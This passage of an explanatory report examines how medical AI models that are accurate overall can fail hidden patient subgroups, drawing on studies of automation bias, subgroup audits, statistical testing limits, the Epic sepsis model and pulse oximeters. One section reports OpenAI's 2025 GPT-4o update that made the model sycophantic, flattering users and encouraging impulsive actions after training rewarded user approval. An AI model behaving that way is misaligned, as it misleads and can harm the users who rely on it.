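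Results on patient data are also discouraging. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that look for 25 conditions in intensive-care records and chest X-rays. When a model declines to answer the cases it is least certain about, its AUC on the rest should rise. Instead, the best standard model's AUC fell from 0.739 when it answered every case to an average of 0.705 across abstention thresholds. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised that average to 0.764, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

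The researchers attribute the problem to overconfidence about under-represented conditions. Their measure probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because among patients who have a condition, it counts any predicted chance below 100% as an error. Even a well-calibrated forecast of a rare event would score badly. But the figures do suggest how the model could miss patients. For one condition, they imply that the model gave the people who had it an average chance of only about 10%. A 90% chance of being healthy counts as a confident answer, so the model would clear such a patient instead of referring the case to a doctor.

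Too much abstention can also be a problem, because people lose the model's help when it abstains on their cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities if the model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

A hospital can have a doctor check every answer, including the confident ones. That protects the hidden group only if the doctor disagrees with the model when it is wrong, and doctors often don't.

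*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The drop was probably about twice as large on the three cases with planted errors, since the averages also include the three cases without them. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

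Good software can mislead doctors too. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 American doctors to read 750 ultrasound images with and without an AI product. Some of the team work for the product's maker. The software raised the doctors' sensitivity from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. But when it missed an abnormality, the doctors agreed with it 70% of the time, and when it raised a false alarm, they agreed 76% of the time. Without the software, they raised false alarms on 19% of normal images. Some of this gap may arise because the software tends to fail on difficult images, but its size suggests that the software's advice changed many doctors' minds.

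If doctors in the 100,000-patient example accepted 70% of the model's errors, at least 280 patients in the hidden group would still get a wrong diagnosis. That is better than the 400 with the model alone but much worse than the 100 with the doctors alone.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by an AI model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. A model that works well on 99% of patients would build trust in the same way.

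Citations may not help doctors resist bad advice either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors were more likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one if they thought the model's references supported it.

Some evidence points in the other direction. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if the first reader was an AI system rather than a person. But overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

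Review also depends on doctors being good at the cases the model gets wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good advice overall but did poorly on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors working without its advice chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions about such cases, so adding a reviewer would not reliably protect those patients.

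A better arrangement is for the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, as the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did. The model then can't influence the first opinion, and each disagreement gives the hospital a case to investigate. This keeps the main advantage of a silent trial even after release, but it saves less of the doctors' time.

### How long a hospital would take to notice

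To find the hidden group in the 100,000-patient example, someone has to look at individual errors and see what the affected patients have in common. Checking whether performance has declined since release would not reveal the group, because the model has failed it from the start.

Suppose a reviewer needs to see nine errors from the group to recognize the pattern, and the true diagnosis becomes known six months after a mistake. How long the reviewer takes to recognize it then depends mainly on how many mistakes the hospital hears about.

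| How the hospital learns of errors | Group errors it learns of per year | Months until it knows of nine | Errors in the group by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows up every patient | 400 | 6.3 | 209 |
| One in ten errors comes to light without follow-up | 40 | 8.7 | 290 |
| It follows up a random 2% of patients | 8 | 19.5 | 650 |
| One in a hundred of the group's errors comes to light, and one in ten of the rest | 4 | 33 | 1,100 |

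Doctors would have made a quarter as many errors in the group over the same periods. In the first three rows, the group accounts for 29% of the errors the hospital knows about, so a careful reviewer has a good chance of noticing it. In the last row, the group's nine errors are scattered among about 230 and would probably look like chance. The last row could apply if the group's disease kills people before anyone diagnoses it, or if patients the model wrongly clears go to another hospital.

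The hospital has to trace about 2,250 patients to find nine errors in the group by random follow-up, however widely it releases the model. If it released the model to 10,000 patients a year and followed up all of them, it would know of the nine errors after 8.7 months, when the model would have made 29 errors in the group. With full release and 2% follow-up, it would know of nine errors after 19.5 months, when the model would have made 650.

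However, a limited release withholds the model from 90% of patients. Over those 8.7 months, that would cause about 1,050 more errors than a full release. A hospital that trusted both error rates and considered all errors equally bad would release the model to everyone and pay for better follow-up. Limited release makes more sense if the hospital doubts that the average error rate will hold in practice, or if an error in an unknown group could be far worse than an ordinary one.

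Software can help search the outcomes. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* describes a method that uses past outcomes to find "pockets" where a model's predictions go wrong, without needing a list of groups to check, and then tests those pockets at other hospitals. The researchers tried it on a severity score that intensive-care units already use, with data from 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals. The score overestimated the risk of death in two of the three pockets that had enough data to test, but only one of those findings would hold under a stricter statistical standard. Death in hospital is also an unusually easy outcome to monitor, because the hospital learns of it at once and almost never misses it.

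### Auditing each hospital separately

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, proposes an audit that hospitals would run before release and repeat afterwards. The method, published in September 2026, looks for groups in which two models trained on the same data perform very differently, because the choice of model matters most there. It gives each group a score:

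*V* = 0.25*D* + 0.25*S* + 0.5*DS*

*D* is the difference between the two models' AUCs in the group, divided by 0.30. *S* is 1 − exp(−3π), where π is the group's death rate. The score is therefore highest when the models differ widely and many patients die. A group becomes a high priority if *V* is reliably above 0.25 and the AUC difference is reliably above 0.05, after a correction for checking many groups.

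Adu Bonsu applied the audit to past intensive-care records, comparing two models for predicting death across 158 groups. None qualified as a high priority. The clearest difference was among heart patients, with a score of 0.193. Of the 208 hospitals in the larger database, 145 had at least 50 test patients, and their scores ranged from 0.032 to 0.394. Adu Bonsu concludes that each hospital should run its own audit, and proposes three possible responses to a high-priority group:

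- collect more data;
- use a temporary statistical adjustment that pulls a small group's score towards those of related groups;
- restrict the model's use until someone has evaluated it further.

The differences between hospitals may be partly noise. In simulations with 25 patients and no real difference between the models, the method still found a difference 60.6% of the time. The rankings of groups from two separate parts of the data also barely agreed (correlation 0.03).

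A more basic limitation is that auditors have to name the groups first. The audit also measures disagreement, so it would miss a group that both models fail equally. The statistical adjustment makes the score steadier but doesn't change the model's predictions. Of the three responses, only a restriction protects patients immediately, and it has to apply to everyone if staff can't tell who belongs to the group.

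American regulators have not settled how much monitoring they expect. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups as well as overall, and encourages them to plan how they will monitor a device in use. FDA guidance is not legally binding even when final, and this guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency was also still developing its policy on generative AI in medical devices and had received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

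### Withdrawing GPT-4o

Software is much easier to withdraw than most products, as an episode at OpenAI shows. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes.

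OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their unease. It had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back the update despite its good results, and it chose to release it.

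The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the release clearly had a problem, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call". It suspects the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

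The small trial failed because it measured users' approval, and the fault was partly that the model pleased users. A larger trial with the same measure would have been just as misleading. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it judged a limited release by how satisfied doctors were with the model.

OpenAI changed its release rules as a result. Problems with deception, reliability or personality, among others, can now block a launch even if user trials look good and the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. This rule suits hidden failures, because the first sign of one may be an expert's suspicion that no existing test can confirm. OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

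The rollback was quick partly because the problem was easy to notice and affected a great many conversations. A failure confined to a small group of users could have lasted much longer. The rollback also could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) illustrates how small such groups can be. The last column is calculated from the figure of more than 800 million weekly users reported in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025).

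| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are OpenAI's own initial estimates, and the categories overlap. They measure how many people have such conversations, not how many the model harmed.

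An automated test rated 92% of the updated GPT-5 model's responses as fully acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the version released in August. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the August version did much better than 27% in ordinary use. Still, it had served the public for weeks with a serious weakness that affected a group of hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests.

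Monitoring such a small group is difficult even when a company knows what to look for. A detector that recognized every user with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would still raise about 14 false alarms for each true case. A small user trial would not help much either, because among 10,000 users, only about seven a week would show these signs.

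## How small a failing group testing can rule out

Much of the disagreement between the four positions is about how much a good test result proves. Surgeons face a simple version of this question when a new operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication missing from one series of patients can still happen in the next. They recommended a formula, which they credit to Hanley, that puts the risk of a complication at up to 3/*n* after *n* operations without it.

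### The rule of three

Statisticians call this formula the *rule of three*. Suppose a model fails on each case with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. If a model makes no errors on 200 patients, its error rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30.

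The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a model that passes has a rate below 3/*n* may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a bad model was before the test.

The rule also needs test cases that resemble the mix of cases the model will be used on, which reliability engineers call the *operational profile*. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two users of the same software can have very different failure rates because their profiles differ. Zhao also warns that 2,000 related tests can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Suppose a hospital tests the model on 60 X-rays from only 15 patients in the hidden group, and the model gets them all right. If the model is always right or always wrong about a given patient,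 the hospital has 15 independent results, and the group's error rate could be as high as 18%, compared with 5% if all 60 results were independent.

### Tests with too few members of the group

If a hidden group makes up a share *p* of patients and the model errs on a share *g* of its members, a random test of *n* patients will contain on average *n* × *p* × *g* errors from the group. For the group in the 100,000-patient example, a test of 200 patients will contain on average 200 × 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.8, errors. The test has a 45% chance of containing no errors from the group and a 13% chance (0.99^200) of containing no members of the group.

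If the model makes no errors of any kind in the test, the rule of three puts *p* × *g* below 3/*n*. The table gives the smallest group, as a share of all patients, that such a test can rule out.

| Patients tested without an error | Model always wrong about the group | Wrong about 40% of it | Wrong about 10% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.75% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.75% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.075% | 0.3% |

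Few real models pass such a test. The one in the example would make about 14 errors on 1,000 patients, which could all come from one hidden group. Even if the hospital tested a million patients and established an overall error rate of exactly 1.39%, the errors could still all fall on a group that makes up 1.39% of patients, with the model wrong about every one of them. Counting errors can't rule out a group that small, however large the test. The table is therefore most useful for a specific kind of error that never appeared in the test, such as a missed aggressive cancer.

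A hospital can learn more if it can recognize the group's members. To show that their error rate is below 5%, it must check the model on about 60 members (3 divided by 0.05) and find no errors. Finding 60 members takes about 6,000 random patients. A model that erred on 1% of the group, as it does on everyone else, would pass this test only 55% of the time. If the hospital allowed one error, it would need 93 members, or about 9,300 patients, and the same model would pass 76% of the time.

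By comparison, 1,000 random patients would usually be enough to show that the model's overall error rate is below the doctors' 3%. Checking whether the model is better overall therefore takes much less test data than checking whether it meets a minimum standard for even one known group.

When the hospital can recognize the group's members, it can also pick 60 of them from its records instead of testing 6,000 random patients. The group is then far more common in the test than in practice, so to get the overall error rate, the hospital multiplies the group's error rate by 0.01 and everyone else's by 0.99, then adds the two. Zhao describes this method, called importance sampling, as a way to estimate how often failures will happen in use from tests that deliberately seek them out.

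Without such a correction, the number of faults found is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. The number of hidden groups found is likewise a poor guide if only the total number of errors matters. Supporters of a minimum standard would reply that a rare fault is no less serious for the people it affects.

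If a group makes up 1% of patients but nobody can recognize its members, a test of 6,000 patients still includes about 60 of them, but the hospital can't work out the group's error rate.

### Patterns that arise by chance

People who search the errors for a pattern may find one that isn't real. In the hip-fracture audit, the model made three errors in six patients with abnormal bones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88% for the true error rate. If the true rate were 12%, three or more errors in six would happen about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

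Six cases are better evidence of whether there is a problem at all. The model made ten errors on 400 X-rays. If those errors had fallen at random, a group of six patients chosen beforehand would have included three or more of them about once in 4,600 tries. But the radiologist chose the feature after looking at the errors. If 100 other features had each marked six patients, random errors would make at least one look this bad about 2% of the time. With 1,000 features, that rises to about 20%. The audit's finding is therefore probably real, though less certain than the first figure suggests.

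Software can check far more groups than a radiologist can. Ten yes/no attributes define 20 groups on their own and another 180 in pairs. If the model were equally accurate for everybody, testing all 200 at the usual 5% level would produce about ten false alarms. Allowing combinations of any number of attributes raises the total to 59,048 groups. Leaving out the combinations isn't safe, because accuracy can depend on them. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of warfarin doses varied widely between groups defined by age and race together.

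The standard protection is to look for groups in one part of the data and test them in another. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) does this with software that searches combinations of attributes for groups where a model ranks cases unusually badly. For each group it finds, the software draws 1,000 random sets of cases from the second part of the data, each with the same size and balance of sick and healthy cases as the group. If the model does as badly on many of these sets, the finding is probably due to chance. A further correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of reported findings that are false. But splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each step. Siegl and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal parts, for training, searching, testing and a final evaluation, so a group that is rare in the whole dataset may have almost no cases in a quarter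 of it.

### Auditing with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a different way to judge how large a gap can arise by chance. Its method, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it compares the model's error rate on examples that have it with the rate on examples that don't. It then creates *decoys* by shuffling the yes/no labels among the examples. Decoys are unrelated to the errors, so any gap they show is due to chance.

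Suppose an auditor has 40 real properties and 200 decoys, and considers reporting every gap of 20 points or more. If 5 decoys have gaps that large, about 1 of the 40 real properties should have one by chance (5 × 40/200). If 10 real properties have one, the estimated share of false findings is 10%, the highest that JANUS allows. The properties that pass must also show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on a second set of examples.

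All the tests used one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and the researchers deliberately made some of the 160 questions harder by requiring more lookups. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to this difficulty. The error rate was 65% on questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties it tested on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

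A separate search program had found groups in those two samples with error rates of 55–57% and 85–93%, compared with sample averages of 44% and 51%. An auditor could easily have reported these groups. In a related experiment on the second benchmark, the one property that stood out from the decoys showed a gap of 36 points in the first half of the data but only 5 points in the second.

The decoys added little over an older correction for multiple testing, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which found the same six patterns at the same 10% limit and none on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for the older procedure. Using more decoys reduced JANUS's false reports.

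JANUS also often misses real gaps at these sample sizes. In simulations, it confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the gap had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time. The property applied to half of the examples in those simulations, which made detection easier than it would be for a small group. In the linked-tables test, JANUS considered only properties with at least eight examples in each half of the data. A group that makes up 1% of patients would reach that minimum only in a test of about 1,600 patients. JANUS checks only the properties on its list, so it can't discover a group that nobody has proposed.

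### When a gap justifies action

A hospital that has measured a gap still has to decide whether to act on it. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for choosing whether to fix the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group.

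They tested the rule in simulations, where they knew which gaps were real.

| Rule for acting | False alarms | Real gaps missed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Combined rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The combined rule cut false alarms by 90% and missed gaps by 70%, but the average loss from its decisions fell by only 19%, probably because it often avoids both errors by postponing the decision, which also incurs a loss. On 38 audits of standard fairness datasets, a rule based on size alone recommended fixing the model 32 times. The combined rule did so 8 times, and in 20 of the other cases it recommended collecting more data. Nobody knows which of those gaps were real, so these audits can't show whether waiting was right.

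The rule did worst when real gaps were very rare. In that case, a version calibrated on other simulations had a loss 54.5% higher than the best possible rule's, because it kept waiting for evidence that arrived too slowly. Fan and Wang suggest that rare but serious gaps may need different treatment, such as pooling data across organizations, deliberately sampling the affected group, or acting as a precaution. Their rule also assumes that the groups are known.

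### The precedent from aircraft software

Engineers found that testing had limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with ten copies running at once, testers would wait more than 100,000 years on average to see one failure.

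Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, removing the first six faults from a program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required failure rate. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often.

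The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. A model and the doctors who check it may also make mistakes on the same cases more often than independence would predict.

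Testing can't establish independence at failure rates this low, although it can disprove it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If engineers begin with no idea how reliable a system is, and it runs for some time without failing, they should give it only about a 50% chance of running for as long again. Similarly, if a hospital started by assuming every error rate was equally likely and saw no missed aggressive cancers among 6,000 patients, it should put the chance of seeing none among the next 100,000 at only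 about 6%.

### What other evidence can add

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. They calculated that if a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. A diagnostic model resembles such a system, because it can read thousands of stored X-rays in an afternoon. Hospitals also rarely need assurance that failures are as rare as one in a billion. But it is hard to find enough patients whose true diagnosis is known.

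Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, replied more directly to the pessimists in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where measurement is possible, engineers who only follow a standard procedure may miss a chance to reduce risk. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take a similar view of AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They consider the established methods, including accelerated testing and monitoring in use, a sound foundation, but think AI systems also urgently need new measurements and safeguards.

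Some statisticians object to the rule of three because it ignores what people knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the test with their earlier knowledge and consider the whole range of plausible error rates, since a deliberately cautious limit can distort later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the caution compounds when analysts combine several limits. The rule can also lead to unfair comparisons. If a model made no errors on 30 patients and doctors made three, a hospital that used the rule of three for the model and the simple average for the doctors would estimate a 10% error rate for both.

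Earlier knowledge can considerably reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a hospital has studied other groups of patients and judges those results to be as informative as 100 patients with two errors among them. If the model then makes no errors on 30 members of a new group, the upper limit on the group's error rate is about 3.6%, compared with 10% from the test alone. But the limit was already 4.7% before the test, so most of the reassurance comes from assuming that the new group resembles the others.

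One response is to avoid relying on a single assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of starting beliefs and calculate the lowest chance of future failure-free operation that any of them implies. This protects an assessor from relying on an overly optimistic starting belief, provided the collection includes some pessimistic ones. To account for hidden groups, the collection would have to include the possibility that the model may do well on every studied group but badly on an unstudied one. Good results on the known groups would then give the hospital little assurance about the unknown one.

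## What the clinical record shows

Nobody knows how often an accurate medical AI model performs poorly for a hidden group of patients, because few models have been checked for one. The published record consists mostly of individual cases, which people often cite together although they show different things. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists four well-known "subgroup-concentrated failures" in clinical AI, but one of them, a sepsis prediction model, was inaccurate for patients in general, and another, the pulse oximeter, contains no AI.

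Each kind of failure calls for a different check. An ordinary accuracy test reveals a model that is bad overall. If a model fails women or children, splitting the results by sex or age will reveal it, and the records already contain those details. If it fails patients with some clinical feature, someone has to think of that feature and label the cases that have it before the results can be split that way.

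### A sepsis model that was inaccurate overall

Epic Systems sells medical-record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Raising alerts in a random 18% of stays would have missed 82% of those patients.

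Most of the patients the model correctly flagged had already received antibiotics on time. Only 183 had not, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one it might have helped.

Epic and the Michigan team got different results largely because they measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is little use to the doctor. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but didn't use the definition of sepsis that matters to hospitals or patients.

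Any hospital could have found the problem by checking the scores against its own records, without looking at subgroups. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites other outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five Epic models and concludes that they generally did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own.

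Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on data from their own past patients, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the first version in all four, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

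| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Share of sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

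The improvement is large, but no hospital can safely rely on another's results. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

The new version may also be worse at predicting sepsis that patients develop in hospital. The researchers suspect this, and its AUC was lowest in the two systems where most cases began outside the emergency department, but they didn't measure those patients separately. When they compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, they found no major differences beyond what each group's rate of sepsis would predict, so a hospital that ran only this demographic check would have missed the likeliest problem.

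The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before staff had a blood count. The researchers excluded them because Epic considers scores without a blood count unreliable at that stage. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's figure from 60% to 42%, although a warning would have gained these patients less than an hour.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first. Publishing a failure evidently doesn't take a model out of use, even when the failure affects everyone and a better version exists.

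### Groups already in the records

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained standard models on three public collections of chest X-rays and on a combined set of 707,626 images. The models' average AUCs ranged from 0.805 to 0.859. The researchers then measured *underdiagnosis*, the share of ill patients for whom a model reported no finding.

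In the largest collection, which also records race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

The result was the opposite in one collection, the X-rays used for the chest-drain finding, where the models underdiagnosed men and patients over 80 most often. That collection had only 37 usable test images from patients over 80, and it came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

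The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models label these patients healthy too often, and are not just less accurate for them. But a model could show the same pattern if it had learned that young people are less often ill and so gave them lower scores when an image was ambiguous.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients and 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill. A model wrongly clears 30% of the ill young patients (60 people) and 15% of the ill older ones (90 people). It correctly clears 720 healthy young patients and 280 healthy older ones. The model misses disease twice as often in the young, but its all-clear is wrong for 8% of the young patients who get one, compared with 24% of the older ones. The researchers saw this reversal in the real data, where an all-clear was less often wrong for women and younger people.

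Anyone who sets a minimum standard for every group therefore has to say which error it limits. If the model determines who waits longest to see a doctor, missed disease seems the more important error to limit.

The true gaps may be larger or smaller than the measured ones. Software extracted the diagnoses from medical reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups, a model that overlooks the same disease is scored as correct.

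These were research models, so the study shows what ordinary training can produce, not what happened to patients. Newer models have the problem too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports underdiagnosis rates that differ by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Pulse oximeters show what can happen after someone has found a failing group. These devices clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin. Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some of them gave readings that were too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*. Fifteen years later, Sjoding and colleagues found that hospital patients who were Black had nearly three times as much *occult hypoxemia* as white patients. *Improving the Accuracy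 and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* defines this as a true oxygen saturation below 88% while the device reads above 92%. (Sjoding and colleagues pooled devices from several manufacturers, so the figure may be unfair to some of them.)

A small difference in average error can hide a larger difference in dangerous errors. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compares 9,023 pulse oximeter readings with blood tests from 1,061 patients. The oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation by an average of 3.5 points in white children and 4.3 points in Black children. But occult hypoxemia, low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses, occurred in 5.8% of readings from white children and 9.6% of those from Black children. This gap remained after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness.

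Comparing only Black and white patients, as people usually do, isn't enough. Among COVID-19 patients with a true oxygen saturation of 85% to 89%, Crooks and colleagues found that pulse oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in white patients. But a systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found that the rate of occult hypoxemia in Asian patients was between the rates in Black and white patients, so the order isn't settled.

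Doctors can't easily correct the error for an individual patient. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which covers US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019, found that a normal reading was less reliable evidence of normal oxygen levels for Black patients than for white patients, even when the device had recently agreed well with a blood test. It is unclear how much harm this has caused. The systematic review found suggestive evidence of worse treatment but too few comparable studies for a firm conclusion.

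### Patients with old fractures

Patients in a failing group may also share a medical history. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) tested a commercial product on hip and pelvic X-rays from 642 injured patients with a median age of 82. The researchers used CT and MRI scans, where available, to establish who had a fracture. Overall, the tool's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity was 86%, but in patients with old fractures its specificity was 29% (confidence interval 13% to 51%).

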